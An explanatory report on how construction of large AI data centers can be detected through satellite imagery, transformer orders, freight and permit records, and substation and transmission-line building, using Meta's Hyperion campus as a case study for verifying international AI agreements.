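# How the construction of large AI data centers can be detected: transformers, substations and cooling plant

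## What has to be built and what an outside observer can see

An AI data center is one or more buildings full of computers that train and run artificial-intelligence systems. The computers use large amounts of electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat, so most of the equipment around the computer halls either brings power in or carries heat out. The largest sites now draw about a gigawatt (GW, 1,000 megawatts), which Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) compares to the demand of a million US homes. Epoch AI is a research organization that tracks these sites through satellite images and public records. According to its *AI data centers* page, the record for the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

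Equipment on this scale takes months or years to order, deliver and install, and much of it stands in the open. A large AI data center may therefore be easier to detect during construction than once it is running, though this is not obviously right. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* makes the case for satellite images. Construction changes a wide stretch of land from month to month, while a finished site changes little, and the cars that come and go show only that staff are at work. But a running site can also be detected by its emissions. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) describes a measurement from orbit of exhaust from the gas plant that feeds Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI data center in Memphis. An observer who missed the construction can also still find the finished buildings.

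Several research groups have proposed international agreements to limit AI computing. Most of the proposals rely on control of the chips. Parties report where their chips are, and inspectors watch those places. The arrangement fails if a party has an undeclared site, meaning a data center that it should have reported but did not. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) observes that if nobody can find hidden facilities, inspectors monitor only the computing that the parties choose to show. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) includes unauthorized data centers among the targets of verification. The warning time is the interval between first detection and the day the site can run. It is zero if the data center is already working when another party spots it, but a party that spots the foundations may have a year or more to ask questions or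 demand an inspection before any chip runs.

### The path of the power and the path of the heat

*Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes how a large data center draws power from the high-voltage transmission grid through a substation, a yard or building at or near the site where transformers lower the voltage to between 11,000 and 15,000 volts. The biggest, called large power transformers, are custom-built and usually rated at 100 megavolt-amperes (MVA) or more. A site needs slightly more than one MVA of transformer capacity for each megawatt (MW) it draws. The average lead time for large power transformers, the wait between order and delivery, roughly doubled from 2021 to 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026).

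Cables carry the power into the buildings, and backup generators feed in at the same voltage. Smaller transformers then bring it down to around 400 volts. In most data centers the power then passes through an uninterruptible power supply, a set of batteries and converters that bridges the first minutes of an outage. A unit in each rack of servers turns it into direct current at 54 volts. Some AI training sites leave the batteries out, because a training program saves its state at intervals and can restart from the last save. Newer designs switch to direct current earlier on the path, at 400 or 800 volts. An outside observer would notice little of that change, since these designs still start from a medium-voltage feed and so need a substation. Some sites also have on-site generation, meaning gas turbines or engines that supply them without the public grid.

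A data center also has to remove the heat its chips produce. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives the example of a rack with 72 Nvidia GPUs, the processors that do most AI work. The rack is a little over 2 meters tall, takes up about half a square meter of floor and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary data center rack. Air alone cannot carry that much heat out of so small a space, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water. The water flows out of the hall to a chiller, in effect a large refrigerator. An air-cooled chiller uses fans to blow the heat into the outside air. A water-cooled chiller, which usually stands indoors, moves the heat into a second loop of water that runs to a cooling tower, where large fans and evaporation release it. At these power densities, some of the equipment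 that releases heat into the atmosphere has to stand outside, so Epoch AI considers the location of such sites hard to hide.

Data centers also use electricity for cooling, power conversion and lighting. In Epoch AI's data, a facility's total power (facility power) is typically about 1.3 times the power available to the computing equipment alone (IT power).

These figures can be used to roughly size a site with 100 MW of facility power and one with 1 GW. The chiller counts below assume air-cooled machines that each remove a few hundred refrigeration tons of heat (about 1 to 2 MW), the size Koopmanschap and Barten give. The substation count assumes about 150 MW per substation, which is what the Memphis utility planned for one substation at Colossus, the older sister site of Colossus 2.

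| Part | 100 MW site | 1 GW site |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | about 77 MW | about 770 MW |
| Racks of 72 GPUs | fewer than 770 | fewer than 7,700 |
| Transformer capacity, without spares | a little over 100 MVA | a little over 1,000 MVA |
| Substations of 150 MW | one | about seven |
| Air-cooled chillers | 40 to 100 | 400 to 1,000 |
| Footprint of a real example | 0.1 km² (Ajman, United Arab Emirates, as announced) | 3.5 km² (OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, about 1.2 GW) |

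A site's area is a poor guide to its power capacity. Epoch AI measured the whole Colossus site, which has about 300 MW, at 0.39 km², while the main buildings at Abilene cover only 0.36 km² of a 3.5 km² campus. The amount of backup generation also varies a good deal. Plans for one data center that Amazon is building for Anthropic list 238 diesel generators, but some of the largest AI sites have far less backup than their peak load would require.

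### The order of work

According to the Federation of American Scientists, crews usually start by clearing the site, laying out the data halls and pouring the foundations. They then put up a steel frame, roof it and clad the walls. Next they install ventilation, cooling units and the substation. Commissioning, the testing done before the site enters service, comes last. The edge of the cleared ground usually marks the edge of the campus, and Epoch AI uses it to trace site outlines. The floor is visible from above only until the roof is on, and its layout may show how many rows of racks the builder intends.

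Song and colleagues put typical construction time at 18 to 36 months. Among the US sites that Epoch AI was tracking in late 2025, the time from the start of construction to 1 GW ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, with the low figure being xAI's own projection for Colossus 2. By default, Epoch AI allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation for work on the interior, racks and network, and it postpones the date if cooling or power equipment has not appeared by then. An observer who first notices a site when its roof is finished therefore has perhaps five months of warning.

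The grid connection often takes longer than the building. The trade magazine Electrical Contractor quotes an industry estimate that US developers wait an average of four years between first requesting power and receiving it. Song and colleagues estimate that the work on the grid side takes 5 to 10 years. A utility may therefore know of a project years before anyone clears the land.

Builders do not always keep to the sequence. Large campuses open in stages, with one hall in service while crews are still digging for another. In 2025 Meta placed GPU clusters in climate-controlled tents, with prefabricated power and cooling modules, before the permanent building was ready. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) dates the land clearing for that project to April 27 and the first structures to June 22, eight weeks later. SynMax sells satellite monitoring, and its dataset covers 138 US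 projects that it watched weekly; it treats the tents as outliers. At such a site, steel and roofing would have been a bad guide to when operation began, but the power and cooling modules still had to be delivered first.

### Satellite pictures

Optical imagery is satellite pictures taken in visible and near-infrared light. Its resolution is the length of ground that one pixel covers, which varies widely between the common grades.

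In images with 10-meter pixels, one of the eight buildings at Abilene, about 45,000 m² in area, fills some 450 pixels. That is enough to see bare soil appear, a building take shape and a roof close over it. A cooling-tower fan 5 meters across fills a quarter of a pixel and can't be seen. At 50 centimeters the same fan is ten pixels wide. The Federation of American Scientists treats this as the coarsest resolution at which an analyst can identify a site's equipment, such as substation steelwork, a line of generators or a cooling tower. The fans on air-cooled chillers are much smaller. A fan one meter wide spans two pixels at 50 centimeters and a little over three at 30, and Epoch AI relies on images of 30 centimeters or finer to count them. At Abilene it counted 24 fans on each chiller. It starts from such counts when estimating how much power a site can use.

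Low-resolution satellite images are free and frequent. Sentinel-2, a European Space Agency (ESA) mission, photographs land at 10-meter resolution. *Statut et Perspectives de la Mission Sentinel-2* (Gascon, 2025) gives its revisit time with two satellites as five days at the equator. According to ESA's *Sentinel-2A Extension Campaign* notice, a third satellite supplements them until December 31, 2026. Epoch AI expects a low-resolution image roughly every three days in practice. High-resolution images are taken irregularly and cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer by the Federation's figures, and a single recent image can cost several thousand dollars. It is therefore sensible to monitor the free images and buy a high-resolution one when they show a change.

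Sharp images also tend to be old, because vendors release archive images more readily than new ones. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) used aerial and satellite images to confirm the locations of US sites, and cautions that some new buildings may not yet appear in the available imagery. This somewhat weakens the public evidence for the claim, since reconstructing a site's history from an archive is easier than detecting construction in its first month, and only early detection gives warning time.

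Clouds block optical imagery, so in a rainy region the gap between usable pictures can stretch well beyond the nominal five days. Longer gaps make it much harder to spot a truck but have little effect on spotting a cleared field. Radar satellites can see through cloud, but the Federation leaves their use on data centers to future research.

### Orders, freight and permits

The observer's other source is supply-chain intelligence, which is information about a project from orders, factory schedules, customs records, freight and permits. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that data centers need many specialized components besides chips, so suppliers' public statements and private documents could help expose a hidden data center.

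Each party that handles the equipment knows different things about it. The maker of a transformer or chiller knows the buyer, the rating and the promised delivery date, often long before the machine is built. A haulier knows the weight, the route and the day of the move. Customs offices see what crosses the border and who receives it, but they don't see equipment made domestically.

Utilities probably know the most about planned data centers, and know it earliest. A developer who wants grid power has to tell the grid operator how much it needs and where. The utility then studies the load, plans new lines, orders equipment and builds. Some of this information becomes public. In Memphis, for example, the utility published a satellite image marked with the locations and capacities of two substations at Colossus.

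Permit offices hold the most detailed documents. US sites normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application lists the number of generators and the capacity of each, sometimes with blueprints and the number of buildings planned. Epoch AI uses these files heavily, but notes that publication varies between local governments and even more between countries, and that plans change after filing. Announcements are weaker evidence than permit applications. Developers had announced nearly 600 US projects for 2026, but by April of that year SynMax expected around 200 of them to go ahead as announced.

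The main difficulty for a treaty party is access. A state can observe another country by satellite without its permission, and Wasil and colleagues class remote sensing among the methods that a state can use alone. But it can see a foreign utility's connection requests only if the host country publishes them or has agreed to share them.

### Telling a data center from a warehouse

Construction signs, the observable results of building a facility, differ mainly in how long they last. Changes on the ground, such as clearing, foundations or a rising frame, continue for months, so even free satellite images with long gaps due to cloud will show them. A delivery is over in days, so a satellite would have to pass at the right moment under a clear sky to record it. The manufacturer's, haulier's and port's records are better evidence. Installed equipment stays as long as the site does, so an analyst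 has time to buy a high-resolution image and count the units.

Cleared land is the first sign and the least specific, since it may become a warehouse, a factory or a housing estate. Rows of chillers are far better evidence of a building's purpose, but they arrive in the last stages, when most of the warning time has gone. An order for large transformers could be both an early and a fairly specific sign, for observers who can find out about it.

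Epoch AI names three features that in combination separate a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory:

- Cooling units outside the building or on its roof, usually rectangular, with fans on top that may look like dark holes.
- Backup generators, which appear as plain rectangular boxes in a row along the building. They lack the cooling units' fans, and exhaust stacks may stick up from them.
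- A substation close by. In the United States it is usually an open gray lot with transformers, steel frames and cables.

A warehouse of the same size has trucks and loading bays around its edges instead. A company's building habits also help identify its sites. After a newspaper reported Amazon data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI searched pictures of the county, found buildings on a large patch of newly cleared land, and recognized them from an Amazon site it already knew in Indiana. That search began with a tip, and the Federation of American Scientists doubts that pictures alone would be enough to find sites without one.

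Any one of these features can be hidden or misleading. In China and the Gulf, substations are often inside buildings, with at most the cables visible, and a substation next to a data hall may serve another customer. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips, although Epoch AI expects that design to become less viable as chips are packed more densely. Koopmanschap and Barten judge satellite detection reliable above about 10 MW, or some 10,000 H100-equivalents (computing power stated as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it), and doubtful below that size, where the cooling plant begins to look like that of a hospital or hotel.

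## Large power transformers: from order to delivery

In 2021 a buyer waited about a year for a large power transformer. By 2025 the average wait in the United States was about two and a half years, and some buyers faced four or more. A site that draws hundreds of megawatts from the transmission grid needs several, so the buyer has to order them long before the computers arrive, and often before anyone clears the land. These long waits may not give other treaty parties years of warning, because most of the wait leaves no trace outside the files of the buyer and the maker, and some buyers now order before they have settled where a transformer will go.

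### A custom-built machine

A transformer changes the voltage of alternating current. It has two sets of copper windings around a steel core. Alternating current in one set repeatedly reverses the core's magnetization, which induces a voltage in the other. The ratio of turns in the two sets determines the ratio of their voltages. In a large unit, the core and windings sit in a steel tank full of oil, which insulates them and carries away their heat. The core is made of thin sheets of grain-oriented electrical steel, which loses little energy as its magnetization reverses. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Large Power Transformers and the U.S. Electric Grid* (2014) puts the core steel in a transformer of 300 to 500 MVA at 170,000 to 220,000 pounds, or roughly 77 to 100 metric tons.

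The design of a large power transformer depends on the substation's voltages, the load, and the space available, so a transformer that suits one substation may be useless at another. As a result, manufacturers keep few in stock and build an average of only about 1.3 units of each design, according to an industry estimate quoted by the US Department of Energy. Utility Dive, a trade publication, cites a count of more than 80,000 transformer types in the US power system.

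Makers rate transformers in MVA because a transformer has to carry all the current that flows, including a part that delivers no net power. The power factor is the ratio of delivered power in MW to the total in MVA. A site that draws 300 MW at a power factor of 0.95 needs 300 ÷ 0.95, or about 316 MVA. Two 160 MVA units are just enough, and an operator who wants to keep running after a failure adds a third as a spare, which brings the order to 480 MVA. Each unit would probably weigh between 110 and 170 US tons, the U.S. Department of Energy's figures for units of 75 and 300 MVA. A 1 GW site with the same power factor needs about 1,053 MVA, or seven such units and at least one spare.

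### From specification to first power

US utilities generally buy large power transformers through competitive bidding, and a manufacturer must prequalify before it can bid. Prequalification includes a factory audit and can take several years, although a buyer only has to do it once for each supplier. The buyer then sends out a specification, and each bidder prepares a design and a price. The winning manufacturer completes the drawings, the buyer's engineers approve them, and the factory orders any materials it doesn't have in stock.

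In the factory, workers stack the steel sheets into a core, wind the insulated copper conductor, and fit the windings onto the core. They then dry the assembly in an oven because moisture weakens the insulation. The tank has to be ready before the drying ends, or the windings would start to absorb moisture again. After final assembly, engineers test the voltage ratio, the power rating and the impedance. A crew then partly dismantles the transformer for transport, draining the oil and removing the radiators and the bushings, the insulated terminals that bring the conductors out through the tank. At the substation, another crew sets the tank on its foundation, refits the parts, fills the tank with oil and repeats the electrical tests. The utility energizes the transformer, connecting it to the live grid, only after these tests.

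A shortage of one part can delay the whole transformer. In 2014, high-voltage bushings could take five months to arrive, and the United States had few makers of them. Electrical steel is a tighter constraint. In 2013, two US companies and eleven other major producers worldwide made it, and only some of them could make the high-permeability grade that large cores generally use. Factories are also slow to expand. An executive of Hitachi Energy, one of the largest transformer makers, told pv magazine (*Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck*, 2026) that production machinery can take two to four years to procure and that new engineers need time to learn custom design.

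### How many makers and buyers there are

The best public census of transformer manufacturers is *Quantifying global power transformer demand and supply amid accelerated grid modernization* (Christoffersen, 2025). Christoffersen, an analyst at the consultancy Rystad Energy, reviewed 324 plants in 51 countries that make transformers above 10 MVA. They belong to 196 manufacturers, of which about 130 can build units above 100 MVA. More than half of those 130 have their headquarters in Asia. In 2010 the United States had only six plants, which met about 15% of its demand for units of 60 MVA and up. Several more have opened since, but the consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimates that imports still made up 80% of US power transformer supply in 2025.

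Most buyers of large power transformers are utilities, grid operators and power-station developers. The International Energy Agency's *Building the Future Transmission Grid* (2025) describes a market where buyers and suppliers have long-standing relationships and data center developers are newcomers. Industrial customers used to buy smaller, more standardized equipment.

A treaty body could keep a list of 130 companies, but recognizing one site's order among everything they sell is much harder. Christoffersen estimates world demand in 2025 at 2,672 gigavolt-amperes (GVA, thousands of MVA) for all units above 10 MVA, so the 480 MVA in the example is about 1/5,500 of the total. Most of the rest goes to ordinary grids and power stations. According to Wood Mackenzie figures in Reuters' *US power companies scramble to secure equipment* (2026), data centers took just under 2% of the electrical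 equipment market in 2020 and could take up to 40% if the build-out accelerates. A large transformer order is therefore better evidence of a data center than it was in 2020, but an observer who knows only that a utility has ordered three 160 MVA units still cannot conclude much.

### The wait from 2010 to 2026

The shortage arose because world demand for power transformers grew 23% between 2019 and 2025 while factory capacity grew less than 5%, by Christoffersen's estimate. *Transformers in 2026*, in the trade magazine POWER, reports that US demand more than doubled for substation transformers and nearly quadrupled for generator step-up units, which raise a power station's output to grid voltage.

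A data center on the public grid needs substation transformers, but many press reports don't distinguish between the two types. The table lists them separately where the sources do. It draws on the sources above, figures from Wood Mackenzie analysts Chopra and Boucher in *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*, and Wood Mackenzie's survey of US supply chains, *Making the connection* (2025).

| Date | Substation or unspecified power transformers | Generator step-up units | Source |
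|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 5 to 12 months from US makers, 6 to 16 from foreign ones | not separate | U.S. Department of Energy |
| 2021 | about 50 weeks | not separate | Chopra and Boucher |
| 2024 | about 120 weeks | 143 weeks | Chopra and Boucher; Reuters |
| Early 2025 | 138 weeks | 148 weeks | Wood Mackenzie |
| Mid-2025 | 128 weeks | 143 weeks (144 in POWER) | Wood Mackenzie; POWER |
| Early 2026 | no comparable average | over 160 weeks | Reuters |

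The 160-week figure applies only to step-up units, though it is sometimes taken as the wait for any large transformer. The evidence for substation units in 2026 is less precise. Roseville Electric Utility in California told Reuters that its wait for large ones was passing three years. Waits also vary widely around the average, and in 2024 they ranged from 80 to 210 weeks for large transformers of both types.

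Every figure in the table from 2021 on comes from Wood Mackenzie, directly or through the press, so the entries do not confirm one another. Other sources also report long waits. The IEA survey that showed the average wait nearly doubling after 2021 also found waits of up to four years for a large power transformer. *Risk 6 material and equipment unavailability*, from the Midwest Reliability Organization, a regional body that oversees grid reliability, gives a steeper rise, from one or two years before 2020 to more than five in 2024. For 2026, Rystad Energy, as summarized by Power Peak Digest, puts waits at more than 24 months for units of 100 MVA and up in Europe and North America, and at three to six years in some cases. Rystad also found that waits had largely stopped growing over the past year. A buyer without a prior arrangement in those regions probably waits more than two years, and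 the worst of the shortage may be near its end.

### A broker who says there is no shortage

Patrick Tarver, who owns the brokerage Bolt Electrical, disagrees with nearly everyone cited above. He told POWER there is no shortage and that he could deliver a standard substation transformer of any voltage class within 12 to 14 months. He thinks utilities cause the delay themselves, because their vendor lists and qualification rules exclude suppliers who could deliver sooner. He also thinks the industry exaggerates the scarcity to keep prices up.

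Tarver measures delivery time from the buyer's approval of the engineering drawings. Published averages usually start at the order, so they include design, approval and the wait for a factory slot. He also sells transformers, at a markup of 12% to 15%, so he has a reason to promise fast delivery. POWER found his account hard to validate and noted that many utilities have legitimate reasons for their rules, such as testing standards and cybersecurity.

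Parts of Tarver's claim hold up. Factories delivered in 5 to 16 months in 2010, when they had spare capacity, so manufacturing itself does not require two and a half years. Foreign suppliers, who now make about three-fourths of the bids to Roseville, typically quote shorter waits and lower prices than domestic ones. Chopra and Boucher report that suppliers raised their margins even as material costs eased, which is consistent with his complaint about prices. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook*, the best direct test of the claim, puts lead times above 12 months for most power transformers and above 24 months for the largest. Tarver's 12 to 14 months is believable for a medium-sized unit from a factory with a free slot, but for a 160 MVA unit it looks like the fast end of the market. The promise to cover every voltage class is probably too strong.

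For verification, the shortest waits matter more than the average, because a party that expects a wait of two and a half years will be surprised by a builder who finds a factory with spare capacity. Tarver's figure also suggests that if manufacture and delivery take 52 to 61 weeks of an average 128-week wait, the factory doesn't start work for the first 67 to 76 weeks. During that time, which is more than half of the wait, the transformer exists only as a contract and drawings.

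### Who can see the order and the journey

The contract is the earliest record, but very few people see its contents. Most US utilities announce neither the winning bidder nor the price, and the bid terms normally bind all sides to confidentiality. Makers do publish their total backlog, which has passed $30 billion at Hitachi Energy, and sometimes announce a group of contracts. Virginia Transformer, a US maker, announced several for data centers, with deliveries in 2026 and 2027. People's Daily's *Why Chinese transformers are in high demand globally* (2026) reports that some data center orders at Chinese makers run through 2027. Such announcements show that data centers are buying transformers, but hardly ever include the locations of the sites.

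If the transformer crosses a border, customs offices record it under the international tariff code 8504.23, which covers oil-filled (formally, "liquid dielectric") transformers above 10 MVA. The code covers both a 160 MVA unit for a data center and a 15 MVA unit for a factory, although weight and declared value help to tell them apart. Public trade statistics give national totals. The bill of lading, the carrier's receipt for the goods, is more useful because it names a shipper and a receiver, but the receiver may be a utility or a freight company. Christoffersen used bills of lading, tender results and satellite images to estimate what each factory can produce. This shows that such records can support a detailed map of the makers, but the study did not try to trace single transformers to their final users.

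Customs records don't cover most of the world's large transformers, because only a minority of transformers cross a border. Christoffersen estimates that trade was around 13% of world demand in 2023. The share may be higher by value, since the IEA's figure of $13.5 billion for trade in 2023 is about a quarter of Christoffersen's $53 billion estimate for the whole market in 2025.

Transport is the first stage that a bystander could notice. A normal railroad load is at most about 100 tons. Heavier transformers travel on a Schnabel car, a special railcar that carries the load slung between its two halves. The U.S. Department of Energy counted about 30 of them in North America. Cobb County Courier's *Supply-chain delays, rising equipment prices threaten electricity grid* reports about 10 suitable cars in the United States, perhaps because it counts only those for the heaviest loads. With so few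 cars, their owners' booking records would cover a good share of the heaviest rail moves on the continent. Some of the 160 MVA units in the example might travel without a Schnabel car, since draining the oil makes them lighter.

To move a transformer by road, the haulier needs a permit from the transportation department of every state on the route. Officials may have to inspect bridges first, and police may close roads. The U.S. Department of Energy describes one transporter that was 70 feet long, had 192 wheels and took up two lanes. Transformers from overseas arrive on ships with heavy-lift cranes or at ports that have them. Large ships broadcast their positions, so anyone can follow the voyage, but the broadcast does not list the cargo.

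Moving a large power transformer attracts attention. In Pittsburgh in December 2011, workers shifted wires, lights and poles to let a 340-ton transformer through, and the local press reported hours of traffic delay. In 2012 the Miami Herald covered another transformer's long voyage to the Turkey Point nuclear plant in Florida. Both transformers were for the known electricity system, and the stories revealed nothing secret. A transformer's trade or freight records could plausibly lead someone to an undisclosed data center, and investigators use similar records for other goods, but there seems to be no published case of this happening.

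### Why a long lead time is not a long warning time

Another party would get roughly as much warning as a transformer's lead time only if it learned of the order immediately and knew which site the transformer was for.

Suppose the transformers in the 300 MW example take 128 weeks to arrive and another 13 weeks to install and test, and the building takes two years. To have everything ready on the same day, the builder would order the transformers 37 weeks before clearing the land. The table also assumes that the haulier applies for permits a month before the move.

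| Event | Weeks before the site can run | Who could know |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer order | 141 | the maker and the buyer |
| Land clearing | 104 | anyone with free satellite images |
| Road permit application | about 17 | state transportation offices |
| Arrival at the site | 13 | anyone with a sharp satellite image taken afterwards |

In this case the order gives an extra 37 weeks of warning to somebody who can read the contract. An outsider gains nothing from it, because satellite images show the cleared land long before the transformers are shipped. With Tarver's 14 months, the builder could approve the drawings 74 weeks before first power, 30 weeks after the land clearing, and the final design would no longer be the earliest sign. The transformer order comes before the groundworks only when the wait for a transformer is longer than the time needed to put up the building. The shortage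 has made that common since about 2023, but it may become less common as new factories open. Rystad Energy expects nearly 200 GVA of new capacity in 2026, with the United States in the lead.

Buyers increasingly order transformers without a particular site in mind, although the calendar assumes that each order has one. The IEA found that buyers in Europe and the United States now book manufacturing slots, whereas they used to buy transformers for delivery. Hitachi Energy has an eight-year agreement with the Swedish grid operator, with deliveries from 2027 to 2032. Roseville buys for projects that it expects five years ahead. ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* reports that some firms pay extra for production slots before they have settled on a site. In such cases, an observer with full access to the manufacturer's order book would see the customer and the date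 but not the location.

The customer's name may not help much either, because the utility often places the order itself and has no need to tell the maker who will use the power. Something similar has happened with gas turbines, which are also in short supply. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer*, published by the newsletter Global Data Center Hub (2026), reports that the oil company Chevron ordered seven large turbines roughly two years before it signed the contract to supply Microsoft with the electricity. The turbine order would therefore not have named Microsoft.

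Order books also contain orders that will never lead to a site. According to The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines*, analysts suspect that buyers inflate the backlog by reserving capacity with several makers at once. If they are right, an inspector who counted orders would look for more data centers than are planned.

Advance buying also affects how fast a site can be built. A long wait for transformers delays a builder who starts with nothing, but one who already holds a production slot or a finished transformer of the right type can build as fast as the other work allows. Stocks of finished units are probably small in the United States. The GAO's *Electricity Grid* (2023) reports that utilities named supply-chain constraints as the most pressing obstacle to having enough large transformers in use and in reserve. Reserved slots are a more important way to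 avoid the delay because they are now ordinary commercial practice, which also means that an early booking is no sign of bad intent.

A transformer order is most useful to those with a right to see it. An agreement could require makers to report every unit above a certain rating and its final destination, and to update the entry when a buyer who has reserved a production slot chooses a site. This register would give inspectors a list of places to check while the transformers were still being built. It would depend on honest reporting by the makers and the governments that supervise them.

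### Countries that make their own transformers

A register of this kind would be easiest to check for imported transformers, because the exporting country has its own record of each one, which the importing country cannot alter. According to the IEA, China, South Korea, Türkiye and Italy together accounted for half of world trade in power transformers in 2023, so a few exporters could together supply a good deal of information about other countries' transformers. The United States imports most of its transformers, although each new domestic factory reduces its reliance on imports. Hitachi Energy plans to open the country's largest plant for large power transformers in Virginia by 2028.

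China's share of world transformer capacity is hard to establish. Chinese sources commonly put it at more than half. Xinhua's *China's transformer output exceeds 300b yuan in 2025* (2026) takes that figure from industry association estimates, and Science and Technology Daily's *Chinese Power Equipment Gains Global Traction* (2026) gives about 60%, spread over some 3,000 manufacturers. An official of the China Electricity Council, an industry body, also used 60% in Yicai Global's *China Logs Record Transformer Exports Driven by AI Computing Boom*, but for all transformers, which would include the small ones that serve a street or a single building. For units above 10 MVA, Christoffersen found that Asia has nearly 60% of world capacity and China has half of that, or about 30% of the world total. This figure is more useful here because it is based on a review of individual plants and excludes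 the small units. There seems to be no equally careful estimate for units above 100 MVA alone.

Even at 30%, the domestic industry is huge compared with the needs of one site. Christoffersen's numbers imply a nameplate capacity of about 3,000 GVA a year in Asia and 1,500 GVA in China. At that rate, Chinese factories could produce the 480 MVA for a 300 MW site in about three hours. Real output is lower than nameplate capacity, but one site's order would still be too small to notice in any national total.

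Much of the factories' supply chain is also domestic. China makes around a third of the world's grain-oriented electrical steel, according to the IEA, but accounted for only 2% of world exports in 2012, which suggests that most of the steel stays in the country. A transformer built in China from Chinese steel for a Chinese site never passes through foreign customs. The manufacturer, the haulier and the utility keep records, but all three answer to the government whose compliance is in question.

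The wait may also be shorter in China. Some Chinese makers have full order books, but the government can move a favored project to the front of the queue. Grid connections are quicker too. The IEA puts the average time to develop an extra-high-voltage line at 1.5 years in China and 8 years in Europe and the United States, a difference due mainly to permitting. Outside observers therefore have less time to detect a project between the first plans and the first power, and fewer public documents to read.

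In any country, a transformer weighing 100 tons or more has to be moved to the site and installed in a substation there. Satellites will usually miss the journey, so a foreign observer without access to the records has to look for the clearing of the site, new power lines leading to it and the substation itself.

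## Substations and transmission lines: Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana

A substation for a gigawatt site covers tens of acres and usually takes more than a year to build, and the lines that feed it can run for dozens of miles. In the United States, the utility may also have to describe both to a state regulator. Hyperion, a campus that Meta is building near Holly Ridge in Richland Parish, Louisiana, is a good test of how much warning the construction and filings give, because the utility's filings and a dated satellite record are both public. Epoch AI measured the campus at 11 km², about three times the size of the Abilene campus. The first public filing came seven weeks before land clearing began and a little over three years before the site's expected start.

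### How crews build a substation

Each line and transformer in a substation has its own bay, a strip of the yard with a circuit breaker to interrupt the current and switches to isolate the breaker for repairs. The bays connect to busbars, which are metal tubes or heavy cables that run along the yard and link the bays together. Tall steel frames called gantries hold up the ends of the incoming lines. The Federation of American Scientists distinguishes substations from switchyards, which route power from one line to another at the same voltage and so generally have no visible transformers.

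The durations below are rules of thumb for a 500-kilovolt (kV) yard on empty ground. The whole job typically takes one to two years, which is less than the sum of the steps because they overlap.

| Step | What crews do | Rough duration | View from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading | Strip the topsoil and level the ground | 2 to 4 months | A bare rectangle with a new access road |
| Foundations | Pour footings for the steel and heavy pads for the transformers | 3 to 5 months | Rows of pale dots and a few large slabs |
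| Earthing grid | Bury a mesh of copper wire that carries fault current into the ground, then spread crushed stone | 1 to 2 months | Narrow trenches, then an even gray surface |
| Gantries | Bolt the steel frames together and raise them | 2 to 3 months | Thin frames, easiest to find by their shadows |
| Busbars and switching equipment | Mount them on insulators and connect the bays | 3 to 5 months | Parallel lines with small objects at regular intervals |
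| Transformers | Set the tanks on their pads, refit the parts, fill them with oil | 2 to 3 months | Large boxes with radiators, often with fire walls between them |
| Testing and energizing | Check the protection systems and connect the yard to the live grid | 1 to 3 months | Little or no change |

Free satellite images can show the grading and the gray stone surface, but a large transformer, around 10 meters long, fills only one pixel. Energizing, the step that matters most to someone who wants to know when a site can run, leaves almost nothing to photograph.

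### How crews build a transmission line

Most of the time needed for a new transmission line passes before construction starts, during work that satellite images can't show. The utility chooses a route, studies its effect on wetlands and homes, applies for permits and buys the right to cross private land.

Crews then clear a corridor, usually 45 to 60 meters wide for a 500 kV line. That is about five pixels in a free satellite image, and it makes a conspicuous stripe through forest. Farmland needs little clearing, so the first sign there may be the tower bases, which are small groups of concrete footings at the end of dirt tracks. Crews then put up the towers, typically three to five per mile, often assembling them on the ground and lifting them with a crane. Last, they pull the conductors, the bare cables that carry the current, through pulleys from tower to tower. The conductors are only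 a few centimeters thick, so they may not be visible even in a sharp image.

Several crews can work on different stretches of a line at once, so its length is only a rough guide to how long it takes to build. For the lines to Hyperion, Entergy Louisiana allows about 18 months, from summer 2026 to the end of 2027, to build two parallel 500 kV lines of about 25 miles (40 km) and a new substation at the far end. An analyst can follow a half-built line to whatever it will supply, which is an advantage over most other signs of construction.

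### What Entergy proposed for Hyperion

Entergy Louisiana is the electric utility for much of the state. On October 30, 2024, it asked its regulator, the Louisiana Public Service Commission, to approve new gas plants and transmission for what the case title calls a single customer in north Louisiana. The commission's *Referral of Interlocutory Ruling to Commissioners for Immediate Review* gives November 8 as the date of the public notice and identifies the customer as Laidley LLC, a subsidiary of Meta.

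Entergy Louisiana's *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025) contains the most detailed public description of the grid works. It presents an agreement between the utility, the commission's staff and three other parties.

| Planned works | Voltage | Size or length |
|---|---|---|
| Smalling substation, beside an existing 500 kV line | 500 kV to 230 kV | 55 acres (0.22 km²) |
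| Car Gas Road switchyard, about a mile from the existing Perryville substation | 500 kV | not stated |
| Two lines from Car Gas Road to Smalling | 500 kV | 30 miles each (about 25 in Entergy's later plans) |
| Eight lines from Smalling to the campus | 230 kV | not stated |
| Six substations on Meta's land | supplied at 230 kV | not stated |
| Line from Mount Olive to Sarepta | 500 kV | 60 miles |
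| Transformer at Sarepta | 500 kV to 345 kV | 1,200 MVA |

The acreage of Smalling comes from a press release by Entergy Louisiana (2025). Smalling will receive power at 500 kV and send it at 230 kV to the six substations on the campus, which will lower the voltage again for the data halls.

The application also covered three gas plants with a combined capacity of 2,262 MW. *Direct Testimony of Devi Glick* (Glick, 2025), written for the Sierra Club, gives planned dates of 2028 for the two plants beside the campus and 2029 for the one at Killona, in the south of the state.

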